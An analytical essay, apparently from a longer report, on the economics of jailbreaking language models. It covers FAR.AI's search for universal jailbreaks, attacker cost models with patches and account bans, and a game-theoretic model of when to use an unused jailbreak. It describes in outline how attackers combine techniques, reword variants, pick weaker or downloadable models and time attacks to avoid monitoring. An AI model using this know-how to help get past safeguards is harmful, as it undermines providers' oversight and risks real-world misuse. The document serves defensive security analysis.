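If the reseller's unpatched copy handles 2% of all traffic, the average attack success rate, weighted by traffic, is 2.8% (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90%). This average can understate the risk because attackers don't spread themselves across versions in proportion to ordinary traffic. Once one attacker discovers that the reseller's copy is unpatched, others can target it directly, with a 90% success rate. A provider should therefore report the highest rate for any version still in service, along with the average.

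The provider also needs an accurate list of the versions in service, which is harder to maintain when a reseller can keep a version for another 16 months or offer it only in some regions. An attacker can probably find an unpatched version more easily than the provider can, because the attacker only has to try the same prompt on every version for sale.

An old, unpatched model is usually less capable than the newest one, so the same jailbreak may yield less from it. This protects against requests that only the newest model can fulfil, such as finding very obscure software flaws, but not against requests for explicit stories, which weak models also write well.

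### Changes behind a fixed name

A business that chooses a fixed snapshot expects it to stay the same, but a provider can change the system around it. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the two models received images but kept the same model names. It announced the fix in its changelog and advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. Without that notice, those customers would have seen the models' answers change for no apparent reason.

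Outsiders can detect an unannounced change by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Because answers can vary even when the model has not changed, the tester has to repeat each prompt and compare how often each answer occurs.

Suppose a change to a model raises how often it answers "yes" to a borderline question from 60% to 70%. By the formula used above for trials of a patch, the tester needs about 350 answers from before the change and 350 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using many prompts makes it more likely that the change will affect the answers to at least one of them, but it also creates false alarms. With 50 prompts and a 5% false alarm rate on each, the answers to two or three will seem to have changed even if the model hasn't. The tester can correct for this by lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% on each prompt, but would then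 need more answers.

The tester's work is much easier if the provider reveals the model's log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. The tester can then read the 60% more or less directly from one answer instead of estimating it from hundreds. The temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens, also helps. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated answers vary much less.

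Both aids are disappearing. OpenAI doesn't offer log probabilities or a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Neither company presents this as a way to hide changes, but outside testers have to send far more requests to learn the same thing.

A jailbreak patch is especially hard to detect because it should leave most answers unchanged. If a new classifier changes the result for 0.2% of ordinary requests, a test of 350 different ordinary prompts has about a 50% chance of missing it (0.998^350 ≈ 0.50). The tester needs prompts close to the forbidden subject, but sending hundreds of those may get the account closed. A rise in blocked requests with no other change suggests a classifier, while a new tone in ordinary answers suggests new weights or a new system prompt.

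Safety auditors want a change log because their results apply only to the system they tested. If a jailbreak worked in 30% of attempts in March and 5% in May, auditors without a log can't tell whether the provider patched it or they used it less skilfully the second time. It is worse if a provider loosens a classifier a week after a favourable audit, because customers will go on relying on a result that is no longer true. Ordinary users want to know whether their own prompts or the provider's change caused a new refusal.

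OpenAI's changelog only partly meets this need. Its August, October and November 2026 entries for the "chat-latest" alias record that the underlying model changed, but not how its behaviour or safeguards differ. No entry from July to November lists a jailbreak patch, although OpenAI has a team for making them. The company probably made such patches without listing them.

A log entry can be useful without describing the jailbreak technique. Once the patch had reached every version, the provider could log the versions affected and the measured change in wrongly blocked requests.

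### When one fix undoes another

A regression is a fault that a later change introduces or brings back. Regressions are a familiar problem in software, and learned safeguards are especially prone to them because training on one kind of case can shift decisions about others. Suppose a provider retrains a classifier and stops a jailbreak that presents dangerous questions as fiction. Novelists then complain, so the provider retrains the classifier on harmless fiction. This fixes the novelists' problem, but the old jailbreak starts to work again.

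After Anthropic reduced wrongful refusals, Opus 4.6 complied with requests it should have refused. Anthropic is more likely to have left this weakness unfixed until Opus 4.7 than to have introduced it in Opus 4.6, because Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 had similar weaknesses. Those models are very different, and Opus 3 is about two years older than Opus 4.6.

Changes unrelated to safety can also cause regressions. A fix that helps a model read images might also help it follow forbidden instructions hidden in a picture, which a classifier trained only on text would miss. A rollback can also bring back every jailbreak that only the withdrawn weights blocked.

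The standard defence is regression testing, in which the provider keeps every jailbreak it has confirmed and retries them all after each change. Testing 200 jailbreaks 20 times each on 18 versions takes 72,000 attempts. At GPT-6.1 Sol's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, answers of 2,000 tokens would cost about $1,440 in total, excluding the prompts and grading. That is cheap enough to do before every release, and a change to one version needs only 4,000 attempts.

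If a jailbreak works 10% of the time, a test of twenty attempts would still miss it about one time in eight (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The provider should also test variants of each jailbreak and, in the same run, harmless requests that earlier versions wrongly blocked. Without the harmless requests, the provider could pass every jailbreak test by making the model refuse more.

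## What a new jailbreak costs an attacker: the FAR.AI measurements

Retesting old jailbreaks protects a provider against attacks it already knows, but attackers can look for new ones. When FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, it also estimated the cost of finding one. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 each to find. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000.

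### How FAR.AI searched

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested those three models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with some of their predecessors. They tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after it returned to service with its new classifier.

The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some blocks carry the harmful request, while others add context, change the form of the text or follow up on the model's first answer. Software combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester built another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work.

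The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

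A language model graded the answers, counting one as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. People checked 600 answers and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. The published numbers of jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have had to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% (0.75 ÷ 0.764 ≈ 0.98).

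### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert attacks were universal far more often than random ones, at 77% compared with 6% on Grok and 46% compared with 2% on Gemini. But the expert attacks mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random ones, so Timm and colleagues think expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective instead of uncovering new ones.

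Grok and Gemini resisted jailbreaks much better in biology than in the other domains. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either model, and the expert attacks found ten for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as its predecessor or more vulnerable, so xAI had apparently strengthened its defenses only in biology.

The difference shows up even without a jailbreak. When the researchers asked the harmful questions directly, Google's system blocked 97% to 100% of the biology requests before Gemini could answer, but less than 3% in any other domain. Anthropic's system blocked every request in all five domains. Blocking at this stage isn't essential, though. OpenAI's system blocked hardly any chemistry requests before they reached Sol, and Sol still resisted every attack.

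Some biology jailbreaks may have gone uncounted, because the grader missed a third of the successful biology answers in the human check. If it had missed a third of them for every attack, even a perfect biology jailbreak would have scored only 67%, below the threshold. The miss rate must have been lower for some attacks, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. This goes further than the technical report, where $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

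### Two ways to calculate the price

The $58 figure is the roughly $3,700 FAR.AI spent on its random search of Grok, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. But an attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, and ten successful attacks may be versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak.

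This imaginary attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure whether they are reliable. The estimate rises if many of the successful attacks share the same building blocks, because a search is less likely to find any of them when they are clustered together than when they are scattered.

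By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Without the quick first test, these costs would be about five to eleven times as high. Hacking was Grok's most expensive domain by this method, at $206, but its cheapest by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak. One likely reason is that many of the hacking jailbreaks were closely related.

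FAR.AI's searches found no working attacks on Fable 5 or Sol, so it calculated a lower bound on the cost instead of an average. If 0.3% of all random attacks worked on a model, a search of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If the share were any higher, a search that size would very probably find at least one. At 0.3%, an attacker would have to try about 333 attacks on average to find one that works. FAR.AI used reasoning of this kind to reach its bound of $14,200.

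The bound depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 random attacks without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same model. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for biology on Grok and Gemini, where its search also found nothing.

For its headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap, FAR.AI compares the $58 average with a bound calculated by the second method. Using the second method for both gives a gap between Grok and the two strongest models of at least 139-fold for chemical weapons and 69-fold for hacking. These figures are minimums because nobody knows the true price for the strongest models.

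### Caveats and the companies' replies

FAR.AI used only attacks that were fixed in advance. It left out methods in which the attacker adjusts each prompt based on the model's last response, because they are expensive to run on so many requests, but these methods work best against strong defences. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute did. Gleave, of FAR.AI, thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

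The prices cover only the API charges of an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Building similar software would take skilled work, and weeks of an expert's time could easily cost more than all the API charges. FAR.AI therefore recommends using the figures to compare models, not to estimate what anyone would pay.

FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Older research found that a jailbreak could cut a model's accuracy by as much as 92%, but newer work from Anthropic found almost no loss in the latest models. Providers therefore can't assume that a jailbroken model will give bad advice.

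Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results should not be read as "a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that the study didn't measure how much the answers would help an attacker, and a severity scale based on that might rate some of the 249 jailbreaks as minor. But differences in severity don't explain why the same attacks worked on Gemini and failed on two of its competitors. Google's biology safeguards suggest that it could have protected the other subjects better.

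Anthropic's spokesman credited the company's "sustained investment" in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, didn't respond to a request for comment. FAR.AI had sent all four companies its full findings before publication, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*.

FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found is fixable, because other companies already use defences that stop these attacks. On that basis, its Minimal Standard lists common attacks that any leading model should withstand. The claim is believable, since two models withstood them. But Timm and colleagues attribute those models' strength to more than a year of work on layered defences, so a company that starts now can't catch up with a few quick patches.

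Providers' rankings have changed since July. The security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models that joined its index in August. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third, though F5 uses different tests, so Grok might still do badly on FAR.AI's. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol.

### Why variants are cheap

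The simplest way to make a variant is to reword the original. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes Italian researchers who got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by changing only the literary style of their requests. Rewording can also get around a fix. GDELT Project's *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* describes reporting biased answers to AI companies, which sometimes fixed them within hours. Changing a few words in the question often brought the bias back. A jailbreak patch can fail in the same way, though these examples were not jailbreaks.

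Attackers can also recombine FAR.AI's 67 building blocks in more than 100 million ways, even with limits on which blocks can go together. If a provider completely blocked one of the 23 blocks that carry the request, roughly 96% of the combinations would remain. But most combinations don't work, so the defender's position is better than it looks. The expert relied heavily on a few effective additions, and a patch that neutralised one of those could weaken hundreds of attacks at once.

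FAR.AI expected providers to have patched public prompts, so it built new versions from the ideas behind them instead of copying them word for word. Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective techniques need no technical knowledge and resemble the tricks people use to fool each other. Almost none of them worked alone, so much of the skill lies in combining them.

Finally, a language model can write variants for an attacker, as it does for a provider training a classifier. Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated software to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The software made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests.

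### How long jailbreaks take to find, and how long they last

In the early years of ChatGPT, attackers often didn't need to find a new jailbreak because they could use one that someone else had shared. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers also identified 28 accounts whose owners kept improving their prompts for over 100 days. A prompt can stay online after it stops working, so 240 days isn't a measure of how long OpenAI took to respond. But a public prompt that old and still so effective would be a serious failure today, when Anthropic can often fix a classifier within days.

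The UK institute's times are a better guide for current models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team at the institute needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and about 7 hours for the second. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the labour cost would have risen from about $17 to about $700.

The trend since then is unclear. The institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026 and often only hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the testers have improved too and the institute had unusual access to Sol's safeguards. Davies called the time taken a "pretty rough metric". His team had succeeded against every leading model it tested, so the safeguards slowed attacks but didn't prevent them.

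### A simple model of the cost after a patch

Suppose a provider patches a jailbreak and an attacker starts trying variants. The patch stops a share g of them, and each attempt costs the attacker c. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds with probability 1 − g, so the attacker needs 1 ÷ (1 − g) attempts on average. The expected cost of one success is:

c ÷ (1 − g)

Even a patch that looks excellent in testing can cost an attacker little to get past. If it stops 99% of variants and each attempt costs 10 cents, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average and spends $10.

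Now suppose the provider also watches for suspicious prompts and closes accounts. Each attempt has a chance d of losing the attacker an account worth A. The expected cost becomes:

(c + dA) ÷ (1 − g)

If each attempt carries a 20% chance of losing a $20 account, it costs the attacker 10 cents plus an average of $4 in lost accounts. Over 100 attempts, the attacker loses about 20 accounts, which raises the total cost from $10 to about $410.

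| Share of variants the patch stops | Cost without account closures | Cost with account closures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 93.6% | $1.56 | $64 |
| 99% | $10 | $410 |
| 99.9% | $100 | $4,100 |

The first row uses the average reduction that Peng and colleagues measured when they tested their best defence on variants. To reach $410 without closing accounts, a provider would need a patch that missed only one variant in 4,100. Detecting attackers is probably easier than building such a patch, and the effects of detection and patching multiply.

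These are averages, and some attackers will succeed sooner. With a 99% patch, half of all attackers succeed within 69 attempts, and almost one in ten succeeds within the first ten, at a cost of about $41. A provider facing hundreds of attackers should worry about these early successes.

The result also depends on the price of a replacement account. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers make bans cheap to get around. If a replacement costs $2 instead of $20, the expected cost in the example falls from $410 to $50. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts expensive without requiring proof of identity. A $100 deposit that the attacker forfeits would raise the expected cost to about $2,010, but the requirement would also keep out some students and hobbyists who can't spare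 $100.

Closing accounts more readily also harms honest customers. If a classifier blocks 10,000 harmless requests a day and the provider closes an account after 20% of blocks, up to 2,000 honest customers lose their accounts every day. The provider needs better evidence, such as many variations on the same forbidden request, rather than a single blocked prompt. Gathering this evidence is harder when requests arrive through a reseller that doesn't reveal which of its customers sent them.

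### Attackers who learn

In the model, every attempt has the same chance of success, but real attackers study their failures. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and what the attacker learns from each failure raises that chance by one percentage point. The attacker then needs about 12 attempts on average instead of 100, and the expected cost with account closures falls from $410 to about $50.

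Sustained pressure seems to weaken current safeguards. The security company Gray Swan found this for chemical and biological misuse in tests published in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Attempts can also be too similar to each other, which helps the defender. If a classifier has learned to recognise a jailbreak's central idea, a thousand rewordings may all fail for the same reason. A patch that stops 99% of variants could let each variant through once in a hundred tries, or it could always let through one variant in a hundred and always block the rest. In the second case, an attacker whose variants all resemble each other may never find one that works.

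Several layers of defence can make g very high if they fail independently. Two such layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99%. But Gleave warns that monitors which read the model's internal activity may fail on the same prompts as the model. He would start by monitoring the model's written reasoning, because a jailbroken model usually still writes openly there about the harmful thing it is going to do.

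Gleave spent much of his career arguing that attackers had the advantage. He now thinks defenders can have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed help over many exchanges, because the model has to understand the harmful goal and keep working on it without any monitor noticing. He is less hopeful about hacking, where harmful and harmless work can look nearly the same.

### Attackers who share or switch

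The cost model also assumes that every attacker works alone. If someone spends $410 on a universal jailbreak and a thousand people use it, the cost is 41 cents each. Making discovery more expensive does little to deter the people who use the jailbreak afterwards. Their access depends on how soon the provider notices and patches again. If the next patch takes five days, access for the whole group has cost $82 per day. Some attackers prefer to keep a jailbreak to themselves so that providers won't fix it, which gives them longer access but leaves everyone else to pay for their own search.

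A jailbreak found on one company's model can also work on another company's, which spares the attacker a second search. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard found a jailbreak that made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images, then discovered that it also worked on Grok.

The most serious problem with the cost model is that attackers can choose which AI model to target. If a jailbreak costs $410 on one model and $58 on another that is just as useful, a sensible attacker will choose the second. Raising the cost on the first to $4,100 wouldn't change that choice. The better-protected provider still gains something, since its own model is used for less of the harm, but the world is hardly safer until the model that is cheaper to jailbreak improves. Missile defence planners decades earlier also had to decide whether it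 was worth continuing to raise an attacker's costs.

Switching to a weaker model only works if that model can do what the attacker needs. It may be good enough for explosives or common chemical agents, but it may not be able to find obscure software flaws.

Downloadable models limit how much an attacker has to pay for such tasks. In FAR.AI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests. A simple bypass raised that to as much as 99.4%, according to Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading downloadable model. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers also has no account to lose, which removes the part of the calculation that raised the cost from $10 to $410.

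## Radar chaff in 1942–43: when to reveal a countermeasure

An attacker who finds a new jailbreak has to decide when to use it, because each use may lead the provider to patch it. A provider with a new defence faces a similar decision, since attackers can't probe a safeguard until it is running. Britain and Germany faced this problem in the Second World War. Both knew that strips of metal foil could blind radar, but neither used them for more than a year because each feared the other would copy the idea.

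### How the foil worked

Radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes from aircraft. A metal strip half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects the pulses very strongly for its size, so a small cloud of falling strips can look like a bomber on the operator's screen. The British called the strips Window, and they are now usually called chaff. Winston Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, compares the material to chocolate wrapping, paper with metal on one side.

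The RAF officer Rob O'Dell explains in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* why Germany was so vulnerable to chaff. Strips about 27 cm long would disrupt both its Würzburg ground radar, which used a wavelength of 53.5 cm, and the Lichtenstein radar in its night fighters, which used 61 cm. Würzburg aimed guns and searchlights. Controllers on the ground also used it to steer a fighter towards a single bomber, which was impossible if the screen showed far more echoes than there were aircraft. In principle an operator could pick out the bombers because they moved at hundreds of miles an hour while the foil drifted on the wind, but this was very hard in the few minutes available.

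### Why both sides waited

Churchill had put the idea to a British air defence committee in 1937, at the suggestion of the scientist Frederick Lindemann, but nobody tested it until early 1942. The tests succeeded, and Bomber Command wanted to use Window at once. Fighter Command objected that the Germans could easily copy it. Britain's night defences also relied on radar, so German bombers carrying foil might have got through as they had in 1940.

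The delay exposed bomber crews to losses that Window might have prevented. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War* puts Bomber Command's losses at 5% on the major raids of April 1943. At that rate, a crew had about a 21% chance of returning from thirty raids in a row (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). Between 5 May and 24 July the command flew 16 major operations, averaging 600 sorties each. If 5% of those aircraft were lost, the total was 480. British experts expected Window to cut losses by more than a third, which would have saved at least 160 bombers. This estimate overstates the harm from waiting, because using Window in May would also have let Germany start on its response earlier.

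On 22 June 1943 Churchill called the heads of both commands together to settle the matter. By then the German bomber force had declined and Britain's had grown, so Britain stood to gain more than Germany from a device that helped bombers. They decided to use Window as soon as German imitation could no longer harm the Allied operations in Sicily. Meanwhile, work on protecting British radar received the highest priority.

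Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, was so alarmed by the results of Germany's foil experiments in 1942 that he banned further work, even on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. His order left German radar operators with no protection against a device that German scientists already understood. Britain also kept the device secret, but had some of its scientists prepare for Germany to use it.

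### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of 24–25 July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped 92 million strips of chaff, which produced radar echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. German searchlights swung about aimlessly, and controllers told their pilots they could no longer guide them. Britain lost 12 of 791 bombers; at April's loss rate, it would have lost about 40. The bombers returned three times within ten days. Together with American daylight raids, these attacks killed more than 40,000 people in the city.

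The Germans did not lose control for long. An officer had already been testing one of the new tactics, Wilde Sau ("wild boar"), that spring. It sent single-engined fighters over the burning target, where pilots could see the bombers without radar. The tactic worked in clear summer weather but caused many landing accidents, because the aircraft lacked equipment for flying blind.

Controllers also stopped trying to follow individual bombers. The foil hid each aircraft but marked the route of the whole stream, so controllers broadcast the stream's position and sent twin-engined fighters to join it. The Germans first used this method, Zahme Sau ("tame boar"), in strength on 17–18 August, 24 days after the first Hamburg raid. A lasting technical fix took longer. From November 1943, some night fighters carried receivers that homed in on the bombers' own navigation radar. By early 1944, about six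 months after Hamburg, most had a new radar, SN-2, whose frequencies the existing foil didn't affect.

The loss rates that O’Dell gives show the recovery:

| Raid or period | Bombers lost |
| --- | --- |
| Hamburg, July 1942, before Window | 7.2% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943, first use of Window | 1.5% |
| The next three Hamburg raids | 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August 1943 | 7% |
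| Average over Germany, November 1943 | 4.1% |
| Average over Germany, December 1943 | 4.4% |
| Average over Germany, January 1944 | 6.3% |
| Nuremberg, 30–31 March 1944 | 11.9% |

Monthly averages are a better guide than single raids, which differ in weather, distance and luck. Churchill wrote that losses fell by nearly half for some months, which is plausible. He also wrote that they never returned to their level before Window, but that is hard to reconcile with January's 6.3% loss rate.

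Window still protected bombers from radar-guided guns after it had stopped protecting them from the fighters' radar. On most nights, fighters shot down far more bombers than the guns did. But on 24–25 March 1944, strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers, and radar-guided guns were credited with 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

### Whether Britain chose the right moment

Air & Space Forces Magazine says the RAF held Window back for more than a year. Churchill thought Britain had released it "at about the right time", though he admitted people still disagreed. According to the blog Weapons and Warfare, Josef Kammhuber, who had commanded the German night fighters, agreed after the war. He reportedly believed German industry could have built enough resistant radars if Britain had used Window earlier, but by July 1943 the V-2 rocket and other work had taken up its capacity. This account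 of his view is second-hand, and German industry still equipped most night fighters with the resistant SN-2 radar within about six months.

Germany did retaliate. From October 1943 its bombers dropped their own foil over Britain, but there were too few bombers to do much damage. The foil was more effective at Bari, in Italy, where it deceived Allied radar during a raid in December. In 1942 Germany had more bombers to spare and Britain had done less to protect its radar, so Fighter Command's case was stronger then than in the spring of 1943.

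### Saving a surprise for an important occasion

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated such decisions as one general problem. A government with a double agent, a cracked enemy code or a secret weapon usually has to risk revealing it to benefit from it. The government must therefore decide whether the current occasion is important enough to justify that risk or whether to save the resource for a later one.

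Axelrod illustrated this with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which a player rolls a die, then either uses the resource or waits. Using it wins twice the number rolled, in dollars, and ends the game. Waiting loses the number rolled, and the player rolls again. Using the resource on the first roll wins $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for at least a three, which wins $9 on average minus 75 cents lost while waiting, or $8.25. On average, waiting for at least a four wins $8, and waiting for a six loses $3.

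Axelrod showed that the best policy for this type of problem is always to use the resource whenever the stakes reach a certain level. Opponents will therefore behave predictably when the stakes are low and save their surprises for a crisis. Leaders who judge an opponent by its everyday behavior may thus be most overconfident when the stakes are highest.

### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the argument to attacks on computer systems. Their attacker knows a way into a target's system that the target may discover and close. Two probabilities describe it:

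- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it.

The University of Michigan's *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* describes stealth as a resource staying undiscovered, but the mathematics only requires the resource to stay usable. Window, for example, still worked for months even though the Germans noticed it at once.

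The attacker knows today's stakes, meaning how much they would gain from using the resource successfully. They don't know future stakes, only how likely each level is. They use the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold T. Let p be the chance that the stakes reach T in any period, and G the average gain when they do. A gain in the next period is worth w times the same gain today, where w is less than 1.

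Let V be the value of the resource before the attacker knows the current stakes. With probability p, the stakes are high enough. The attacker gains G and has a chance S of still having a resource worth V in the next period, which is worth wSV today. With probability 1 − p, the attacker waits and keeps only the chance that the resource survives unused, worth wPV. So:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Moving every term with V to the left gives:

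V × [1 − wP + pw(P − S)] = pG

and therefore:

V = pG ÷ [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, as on a die, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.5. With P = 0.9 and a threshold of 3, p is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so the top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43, and V is about 7.0. The other thresholds do worse:

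| Threshold | Chance of use, p | Average gain, G | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4 | 6.80 | 6.06 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 6.98 | 5.45 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5 | 6.76 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 5.91 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 4.00 | 1.82 |

When P is 0.5, the attacker is as likely to lose the resource by waiting as by using it, so the attacker should use it at once, whatever the stakes.

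Comparing the two choices directly gives the same threshold. Using the resource at stakes s is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the attacker does at least as well by using it if s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value given up by using it. In the example with P = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 6.98, or about 2.5, so the resource is worth using at stakes of 3 but not at 2.

Waiting is more valuable when stakes are occasionally very high. If the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy with P = 0.9 is to wait for a 16 or a 32. If the stakes never change, waiting can't bring a better occasion, so the best policy is to use the resource at once and keep using it. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who exploit stolen credit card details.

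Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to real cases. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan, China halted its exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. At the time, China supplied 97% of the world's exports and could probably have kept that position for years. After the halt, other countries invested in their own production, so China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute. They made this judgement knowing how the dispute had turned out, and they admit that the gains from a real operation are difficult to estimate.

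The model fits Window only roughly. Britain's main worry was retaliation, which the formula doesn't show separately. If each use lets the enemy do damage D in return, the stakes must be at least D + w(P − S)V. With D = 2, the best threshold in the example rises from 3 to 4. By protecting its own radar, Britain reduced D, which made it worthwhile to use Window sooner. Britain could also expect higher stakes later because it knew its bomber force was growing, whereas in the model each period's stakes are a fresh roll of the die.

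### An attacker with an unused jailbreak

A jailbreak fits the model better, because a provider can patch it after noticing it. Stealth depends on how well the provider monitors conversations and how quickly it responds. Persistence depends on whether someone else reports the same technique or whether the provider happens to block it while fixing something else.

Many software flaws have very high persistence. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which found that others independently rediscovered only 3–5% of them over three years. Jailbreaks are probably less persistent, because others could find similar ones and providers replace their models every few months. FAR.AI found dozens of jailbreaks for Grok by combining published techniques at random.

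Using the same six stakes, the formula shows how a provider's efforts might change an attacker's best policy:

| Persistence, P | Stealth, S | Best threshold | Value to the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.92 |

Bounties and outside testing lower persistence, because they help the provider find jailbreaks that nobody has used yet. The attacker can respond by using the jailbreak sooner, so in this example its value falls by only 9%. Better monitoring lowers stealth, and an equally large fall in stealth reduces the value by 35%, because the attacker has no easy way to avoid the loss. These percentages depend on the chosen numbers, but a provider can expect bounties and outside testing to make attackers act sooner and better monitoring to make them wait longer.

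Better monitoring can therefore make a service look safer in the provider's records than it is. Someone who sells access to jailbroken models earns about the same every day and has little reason to wait. Someone who wants help with one serious attack may keep a good jailbreak unused until the rest of the attack is ready. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential targets not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low. A month with few recorded jailbreaks is weak evidence that nobody has a universal one.

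### A provider with an unreleased defence

A provider could also save a new classifier for an emergency. It might work better then, because attackers can't study it while it is unused. For ordinary misuse this is a bad idea, because attacks happen every day and the stakes are fairly constant.

Suppose a new classifier would stop 100 serious jailbreaks a month, and each month of use gives attackers a 50% chance of finding a permanent way around it. Ignoring discounting, the provider can expect it to stop 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, or 200 in total. If the provider waits a month to deploy it, there is perhaps a 10% chance that attackers will have moved to methods the classifier doesn't cover. The expected total then falls to 180, and the 100 jailbreaks it would have stopped during that month succeed.

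Waiting can make sense if the provider knows that jailbreaks will soon do more harm. Suppose it will launch a much more capable model next month, and each jailbreak will then do three times as much harm. Releasing the classifier now prevents as much harm as 100 + 0.5 × 600 = 400 of today's jailbreaks would do, while saving it for the launch prevents as much as 0.9 × 600 = 540 would. But this assumes that the provider never improves the classifier. If regular retraining raises the classifier's chance of surviving each month of use above 85%, releasing it now prevents more harm. Attacks on a running classifier also supply the examples that the provider needs for retraining.

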